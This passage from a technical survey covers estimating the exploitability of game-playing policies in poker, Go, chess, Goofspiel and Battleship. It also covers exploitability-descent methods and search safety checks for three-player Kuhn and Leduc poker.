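| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | – | 1.53 |
| Leduc poker | random play | 4.74 | 4.72 | 4.07 |
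| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | – | 4.46 |

The network found between 86% and 97% of the true value. These were easy targets, though, since the A2C policies were slightly more exploitable than random play.

They also compared the method with local best response on trivial hold'em policies. Against a policy that plays at random, the trained searcher found 8.71 of the 8.80 big blinds of NashConv, and local best response found 5.69. Against a policy that always calls, the searcher found 1.61 of 2.33, while local best response found 2.31 because its rule of thumb fits that opponent exactly. The game is no-limit hold'em in the paper's text but limit hold'em in the table's caption. The caption is probably right, since 2.33 is twice the value that Johanson and colleagues computed for always calling in the limit game.

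Timbers and colleagues then tried the method on their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play. Using only its policy network, their Go agent won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The searcher still learned to beat the agent consistently no matter how much search the agent used, but finding the exploit took longer when the agent searched more.

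The searcher exploited the scoring rules by not passing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed. The agent's network predicted a win with high confidence, but under the computer rules, stones that human players would have removed as dead still counted, so the searcher won. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen such positions only early in its training and had forgotten that they were losing. This is a real weakness under the rules the agent trained on, but it does not mean the agent plays Go badly by ordinary standards.

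In chess, the searcher beat an agent saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against those saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the searcher, which starts from random weights, never won a game against the later agents and so had nothing to learn from. Even with search, those agents could not beat the chess program Stockfish above difficulty level 5, so the searcher's failure was due more to its own limits than to their strength.

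The method also takes a lot of computation. The large experiments used 68 TPUs for a day. In Leduc poker the search took 150 seconds, whereas the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds. The method also needs an explicit list of probabilities for everything the opponent may be hiding, which is feasible in poker but not in Stratego.

### NashDreamer's protocol, September 2026

Most current work drops the search and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning program as the opponent. Holeček and Lisý describe this protocol in detail for NashDreamer, which trains policies partly on games generated by a learned model of the rules. They use the protocol for Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board, which are both too large for exact calculation.

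1. Freeze the policy at a checkpoint.
2. Train ten PPO opponents against it from each seat, with different random seeds, for 3,000 gradient steps each. These use no entropy bonus, because a best response has no need to be random.
3. Play 100,000 games with each opponent to measure its average payoff.
4. Take the highest of the ten payoffs in each seat and add the two seats together. The sum estimates NashConv.
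5. Mark the result with a dagger if the trained opponent earns less than the frozen policy earns against itself. Copying the frozen policy would have earned that much, so the search has failed.

The dagger marks only gross failures, since an opponent that barely beats the copy goes unmarked even if a true best response would win far more. Choosing the highest of ten measured payoffs can also overstate the result. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and all ten opponents are equally good, the overstatement is at most about 0.005 per seat, which is small compared with the differences below.

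Holeček and Lisý ran each training method ten times, on about 1.9 million real games per run. The table gives the estimated NashConv at the end of training, which is twice the exploitability. It lists both the estimate from the best of the ten PPO opponents and the average over all ten.

| Method | Goofspiel, best | Goofspiel, average | Battleship, best | Battleship, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
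| Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.168 | 0.093† | 1.169 | 0.912 |

In Goofspiel, the learned model halved the estimate for R-NaD but had no effect on the estimate for MMD. In Battleship, it helped MMD and left the estimate for R-NaD roughly unchanged. The dagger applies to two of the ten training runs, and only when averaging over the PPO opponents.

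Exact NashConv is available for three smaller games. In phantom tic-tac-toe, NashDreamer reached R-NaD's final level with about a quarter as many real games, and it also reached that level sooner in five-card Goofspiel. In Leduc poker, NashDreamer with default settings did worse than plain R-NaD because the model never properly learned the opening deal.

### How a weak search misranks two policies

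Play matching pennies twice in a row, with both coins shown after each round, and let the searcher win 1 for a match and lose 1 otherwise. Compare two policies for the other player:

- the *biased* policy lays heads with probability 0.6 in both rounds;
- the *repeating* policy lays heads or tails with equal probability in the first round and the same side again in the second.

A best response to the biased policy always plays heads and earns 0.2 per round on average, or 0.4 in total. A best response to the repeating policy earns 0 on average in the first round and 1 in the second, because the second coin always repeats the first, for a total of 1.

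Now suppose the searcher must choose its second coin without using what it saw in the first round. It still earns 0.4 against the biased policy, but it earns 0 against the repeating policy, because each of that policy's coins, taken alone, is heads half the time. The weak search therefore rates the repeating policy as unexploitable and the biased one as exploitable, even though the repeating policy loses two and a half times as much to an opponent that remembers the first round.

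Lisý and Bowling encountered this problem in real poker. With only fold and call, their searcher won nothing from a policy that always calls and 7.1 big blinds per hand from one that raises at random half the time. When the searcher could also bet the pot or go all-in in the last two rounds, it won 49.0 from the first and 24.4 from the second. A best response to always calling wins about 50. It waits for all the cards and goes all-in with the better half of its hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing a quarter, for an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 big blinds per hand.

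### What an estimate can establish

Write *E* for a policy's true exploitability, *L* for the amount a search found and *s* = *E* − *L* for the amount it missed. Apart from sampling error, *s* is never negative. A found exploit therefore shows that *E* is at least *L*, however crude the search was. To show that policy A is more exploitable than policy B, the estimates have to satisfy

$$L_A - L_B > s_B,$$

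because $E_A$ is at least $L_A$ and $E_B$ equals $L_B + s_B$. In the coin example the difference is 0.4, but the search missed 1 on the repeating policy. In 13-card Goofspiel, the estimates for R-NaD and for NashDreamer with R-NaD differ by 0.188, so the ranking is right if the search missed less than that on NashDreamer's policy. Nobody knows how much it missed. But the average PPO opponent found 0.075 less than the best of the ten, so a single run can clearly miss an amount of that order.

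When a search finds no exploit, how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how often the search finds exploits that do exist. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

Testing the searcher on policies with known exploitability gives some idea of its strength, but only if those policies are about as strong as the one being evaluated. Success against random play in Leduc poker did not carry over to the later chess agents. Training longer is another check. If doubling the training budget still raises the estimate, the search had not finished. A flat estimate is less informative, since the searcher may be stuck, as it was in chess.

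### Why wins against other programs are not enough

A match between strategies A and B is a search for the best response to A with B as the only candidate. If B wins 0.1 per game from A, averaged over both seats, then A's exploitability is at least 0.1, but the match gives no upper bound on B's exploitability.

When programs beat one another in a circle, their tournament ranking can depend on which programs entered, as rock-paper-scissors shows. In a tournament of five programs, two always play rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors and one mixes all three evenly. Paper beats both rocks and loses to scissors, so it finishes first with a total of +1. The even mixture finishes with 0, although it is the only one that no opponent can exploit. If a second scissors player replaces one of the rocks, paper finishes last.

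Head-to-head results can also be a poor guide to exploitability in larger games. Of the seven programs Johanson and colleagues tested, Rockhopper beat all the others in the 2010 competition, but its exploitability was 300. Hyperborean, which lost to it by 3 ± 2, had the lowest exploitability at 135. Act1 lost to Slumbot in 2016 but was less exploitable by local best response. In Leduc poker, a nearly exact CFR+ policy won only 0.72 chips per game from Timbers and colleagues' A2C policy, about 30% of what a best response would have won, because an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

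Holeček and Lisý played a million games in each seat for every pairing of training runs. In 13-card Goofspiel, NashDreamer with R-NaD won 49.7% of its games against plain R-NaD, although its estimated NashConv was less than half as large. In Battleship, NashDreamer with R-NaD beat all four other methods, but only R-NaD with replayed games had a higher estimated NashConv at the end of training. Plain MMD lost to every other method and had the second-lowest estimate. Yu and colleagues found that match results and exploitability estimates broadly agreed in their three large games, but this agreement is not guaranteed.

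### Bounds from imitation error

Some programs learn by copying records of expert play. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that even when the copy is close to an equilibrium policy, it is hard in general to use the copying error to calculate its distance from equilibrium instead of searching for a strong opponent.

Even a copy that perfectly matches the records can be exploitable. Equilibrium players may never enter some part of a game because entering it would lose, so the records don't show how to play there, and the copy may play it badly. An opponent who enters that part can win an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

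The other difficulty is computational. Bergerault and colleagues measure the copying error by how much the copy and the expert differ in how often each situation and action occurs. The smallest equilibrium gap (the largest deviation gain) that a policy with a given error could have is the tightest possible lower bound on exploitability from the error alone. They prove that computing this bound is PPAD-hard, even for a two-player game with one move each and known payoffs. No efficient algorithm is known for the hardest problems in the class PPAD, which include finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game. The proof shows that an efficient way to compute the bound would also identify which actions an equilibrium uses, which makes the equilibrium easy to find.

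The theorem concerns only the best case over all policies with a given error. For one particular policy in a known one-move game, the gap is easy to compute by trying every action. The theorem is also stated for general two-player games, and its proof does not carry over to zero-sum games, where linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.

Bergerault and colleagues give an efficient upper bound for the case in which every expert's policy is best whatever the others do. With *n* players, an average copying error of ε per player and a discount factor γ, the gap is at most 2*n*ε/(1 − γ)². For two players, an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, and the largest possible gap is 20. Poker and Stratego fall outside this case because the best way to play depends on what the opponent does.

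## Three-player Kuhn poker: descending on exploitability with more than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a payoff. Even if every player follows their part of some equilibrium, one of them can earn less than those equilibria would give. Equilibria are also much harder to find, and the convergence guarantees for CFR, fictitious play and regularised self-play no longer apply.

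One method uses gradient steps to lower a loss made from the players' deviation gains. Ganzfried tested it on three-player Kuhn poker in 2026. This section follows his convention that exploitability is the largest deviation gain of any player.

### Equilibrium policies that do not fit together

In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a four-card deck (jack, queen, king and ace). The players take turns to check or bet one more chip, and once someone has bet, the others can only call or fold. The highest card among the remaining players wins the pot. Each player has 16 information states, one for each card in each of four betting situations.

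Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria by studying the output of CFR and then proved them correct. In all of them player 2 loses 1/48 of a chip per game. Player 2 can bluff with weak cards up to a quarter of the time without breaking the equilibrium. Bluffing more within this range doesn't change player 2's loss, but it moves up to 1/96 of a chip per game from player 1 to player 3. Player 1 cannot win this back by changing policy, so exploitability is zero at every bluffing rate in the range.

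A player can also lose more when the players' policies come from different equilibria. When the first two players check, player 3 always bets with an ace, never bets with a king, and bluffs with either a jack or a queen. In one equilibrium, player 3 bluffs only with the jack, so player 2 can afford to call one bet in eight with a queen after player 1 folds. In another, player 3 bluffs only with the queen, so when player 2 holds the queen, the bet must come from an ace. Player 2 holds the queen and player 3 the ace in 2 of the 24 possible deals. If player 2 keeps calling at the same rate, the calls cost another 2/24 × 1/8 = 1/96 of a chip per game, which increases player 2's equilibrium loss by half.

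To avoid this, Szafron and colleagues recommend that player 2 bluff equally often with the jack and the queen, and that player 3 bluff only with the queen. These choices secure the players' equilibrium payoffs only if the other players also use policies from the same family. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, found that the set of equilibria has a very complex structure even with few cards.

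### PPAD-hardness

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of nodes joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each node and one out of it. A short program lists any node's neighbours. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the path cannot loop back on itself or go on for ever, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in the class efficiently. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

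*Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (2021) credits the hardness results for two-player and three-player games to two papers from 2009. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) notes that approximating an equilibrium is also hard, and that finding one with a high total payoff is NP-hard.

Being zero-sum does not make three-player poker easier to solve. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The equilibria stay the same, so an efficient method for three-player zero-sum games would also solve every two-player game.

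These results concern the worst case, and small games can still be solved exactly. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, writes the equilibrium conditions of four-card Kuhn poker as equations with products of variables and gives them to a general solver. Some of the variables measure how far each sequence of actions falls short of a best response, and this shortfall cannot exceed the range of payoffs, 6 chips. With bounds like this, the solver found an equilibrium in under 17 seconds, but it found none in 300 seconds without them. An earlier version of the exact method did not solve the five-card game in eight hours.

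### Descent on the summed gains in one-move games

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, minimise NashConv directly in games where everyone moves once, at the same time. If the payoffs do not already sum to zero, they add the paying player described above. The players' current payoffs then cancel, and NashConv becomes

$$\sum_i \max_{a}\, v_i(a, \pi_{-i}),$$

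the total that best responses would earn. At each step the program finds every player's best action, holds it fixed and differentiates the sum. All the players' policies are softmax functions of free parameters, and the program updates them together.

In random games with two to six players and ten actions each, 1,000 steps of this method came closer to equilibrium than fictitious play or regret matching did. It also did best in nine types of many-player games from GAMUT, a standard collection of one-move games, though fictitious play did fairly well in most of them.

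Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/*T* as the method approaches a local minimum, if payoffs are convex in the policies. With a single opponent, the payoff of a fixed action is linear in the opponent's policy, so the condition holds. With two opponents, the payoff generally contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, which are not convex. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the games the method is for. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but it jumps whenever a best response switches to another action.

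A small example shows what can go wrong. Player 1 earns 0.1 for choosing top and nothing for bottom, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing left against top or right against bottom, and otherwise nothing. The only equilibrium is top and left. Let *p* be the probability of top and *q* the probability of left. For *p* of at least 0.5, NashConv is

$$0.1(1-p) + (2p-1)(1-q),$$

and for smaller *p* the second term is (1 − 2*p*)*q*. At *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, it equals 0.05. Raising *p* to 0.51 gives 0.065, lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.055, and changing *q* alone makes no difference. Descent can therefore settle at this point although player 1 is throwing away 0.05 per game. If each player simply followed their own payoff, player 1 would move to top and player 2 would follow to left. The sum holds player 1 back, because a move towards top makes player 2's present policy more exploitable.

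### Projected exploitability descent

Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent (PED) applies the same idea to games with several moves and hidden information. It represents each policy as a sequence-form vector $x_i$ and repeats three steps.

1. For each player, compute a best response $b_i$ to the others' policies by linear programming.
2. Hold the best responses fixed and differentiate NashConv:

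$$g_i = \sum_j \nabla_{x_i}\left[v_j(b_j, x_{-j}) - v_j(x)\right].$$

3. Move $x_i$ by $-\alpha g_i$, where α is the step size, and replace the result with the nearest vector that satisfies the sequence-form conditions.

The vector $g_i$ is a subgradient, so when several best responses tie, any of them can be used to compute it. In poker the current payoffs $v_j(x)$ sum to zero and drop out of $g_i$, so each player changes their policy to reduce what the others' best responses would earn. In the two-player algorithm of Lockhart and colleagues, each player could lower their own part of NashConv separately. With three players, each best-response value depends on two other players' policies, so NashConv no longer splits into parts that each depend on a single player's policy.

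Dohmatob's primal-dual method avoids the projection in step 3, but the projection is practical in a game this small. With five cards, each player has 20 information states and 40 action sequences.

### Why the algorithm minimises the sum

Ganzfried judges the result by the largest gain but minimises the sum, because the sum is smoother. The gradient of the largest gain reflects only one player's incentive at a time and changes abruptly when another player's gain becomes the largest. The largest gain also loses the cancellation of current payoffs. In matching pennies, with *x* and *y* running from −1 to 1, the sum of the gains is |*x*| + |*y*|, which is convex. The largest gain is

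$$\max\left(|y| - xy,\; |x| + xy\right),$$

which still contains the product *xy* and is not convex. Minimising the sum is safe because the largest gain never exceeds it.

In the five-card game, minimising the sum led to a final exploitability of 0.0016 chips, while minimising exploitability directly led to 0.0236, almost 15 times as much. Low exploitability is still a poor guide to what each player earns. In the four-card game, player 2's choice between equilibria moves up to 0.0104 chips between the other two players, more than six times the 0.0016 reached in the five-card game.

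### Comparison with fictitious play and CFR

All three algorithms started from uniform policies and ran for 20,000 iterations. Ganzfried measured the average policies for fictitious play and CFR, and the latest policies for PED. With more than two players, CFR's guarantee covers only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over all players' plans that no player would want to opt out of in advance. The players' separate average policies therefore need not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

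In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then became much more exploitable. Fictitious play also improved quickly, but its exploitability kept oscillating. PED started more slowly but improved almost continuously. It ended with about the same exploitability as fictitious play and a clearly lower NashConv.

In the six-card game, PED again improved steadily, but fictitious play and CFR were ahead of it on both measures throughout the run. Adding one card reversed the ranking, so PED's steady improvement does not indicate that it will end up closer to equilibrium than the other two methods.

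Since the older algorithms were strongest early on, Ganzfried ran fictitious play or CFR for 100, 500 or 1,000 iterations, then continued with PED from the least exploitable policies found. Fictitious play was the better starting method, and 1,000 iterations worked slightly better than 500. The combination brought both exploitability and NashConv well below 0.0001. A good starting point matters because the loss has local minima, and Ganzfried suggests running fictitious play from several random starting points and continuing from the best result.

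PED has no convergence guarantee and has been tested only on two sizes of one very small game. There is no standard collection of many-player games with hidden information comparable to GAMUT. Three-player Leduc poker is the obvious next test, but Ganzfried says its sequence-form payoffs are too large to store explicitly. A program could in principle avoid storing them by computing the same subgradients while traversing the game tree. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, have already computed exact best responses in three-player Leduc.

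### Estimating the loss from sampled play

With many players, even a one-move game can be too large to write down. Seven players with 21 actions each have about 1.8 billion combinations of actions, so a program can evaluate only a sample of them. In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) lowered the average deviation gain in games of this size.

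Sampling makes the best-response term too large. In one example, player 1 has three actions, and player 2 mixes two actions evenly. Player 1's first action pays 0, the second pays 1 or −2, and the third pays −2 or 1, depending on what player 2 does. The first action is best, since the others average −0.5. But it is never the best response to a single sampled action by player 2, because either the second or the third always pays 1.

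An entropy bonus softens the best response and reduces this bias. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues start with a very strong bonus, under which uniform play is the only equilibrium, and weaken it gradually. In almost all games this traces a single path to one particular equilibrium, which partly settles which equilibrium to choose. They prove convergence only for exact gradients and under assumptions about the path.

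The 2023 paper by Gemp and colleagues replaces the loss with one that can be estimated from samples without bias. At an equilibrium that uses every action, all of a player's actions have the same expected payoff, so the new loss sums the squared differences between each action's payoff and the player's average over actions. An entropy bonus ensures that equilibria use every action.

Squaring a single sample would bring the bias back, so the method multiplies two independent samples. In matching pennies, if player 2 plays heads with probability 0.6, player 1's actions have expected payoffs of 0.2 and −0.2, and the squares add up to 0.08. A single sampled coin gives payoffs of 1 and −1, whose squares always add up to 2. With two sampled coins, the products add up to 2 if the coins agree, which happens 52% of the time, and to −2 if they differ. The average is 2 × 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08, which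 equals the exact sum of squares.

Each estimate in this example is 25 times the size of the quantity it estimates, which shows the method's weakness. In *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a substitute, Nash Advantage Loss, that lowers the variance by several orders of magnitude and converges faster. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) explains that this loss needs only one random variable.

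In the 2023 experiments, descent on these losses matched or beat older methods in some games, but saddle points slowed it in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops between battlefields.

All these methods apply to one-move games. A game with several moves becomes a one-move game if each complete plan counts as one action. But even in four-card Kuhn poker, whose tree has 601 nodes, each player has 2^16 = 65,536 plans, which makes about 3 × 10^14 combinations across the three players. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras leave games with hidden information to future work.

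### Search during play with three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gadget described earlier ensures that searching during play does not increase a poker program's exploitability. The argument relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, searches without such a guarantee.

Li and Huang show why the choice between the sum of the players' gains and the largest gain matters for search. In one of their two-player examples, the first player can end the game and win 1 or let the second player move, and the second can then accept a draw or win 1. If the first player lets the second move and the second accepts a draw, each could gain 1 by deviating. If a search corrects the second player's mistake, that player's gain drops to 0, but the first player now loses 1 where ending the game would have won 1, a gain of 2. NashConv stays at 2,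 while the largest gain doubles. With three players, a searcher can also shift 1 from one opponent's payoff to the other's without lowering its own.

For three or more players, Li and Huang bound how much a search can raise the largest gain from a best response. After each search, a program computes how much each opponent could gain from a best response in that part of the game. If the bound is too high, the program keeps the old policy. Li and Huang tested this on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, counting a change as harmful if it raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 antes.

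| Game | Harmful changes, best response to the old policies | Harmful changes, standard gadget | Gadget changes that the check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | 80% | 29% | 41% |
| Leduc | 12% | 2% | 86% |

The check accepted no harmful changes, but it was overcautious in Kuhn poker, where 71% of the gadget's changes were harmless and it accepted only 41%. The check applies to searches that continue to the end of the game. Programs for larger games usually stop earlier and estimate the rest, and Li and Huang name that case as the main open problem.
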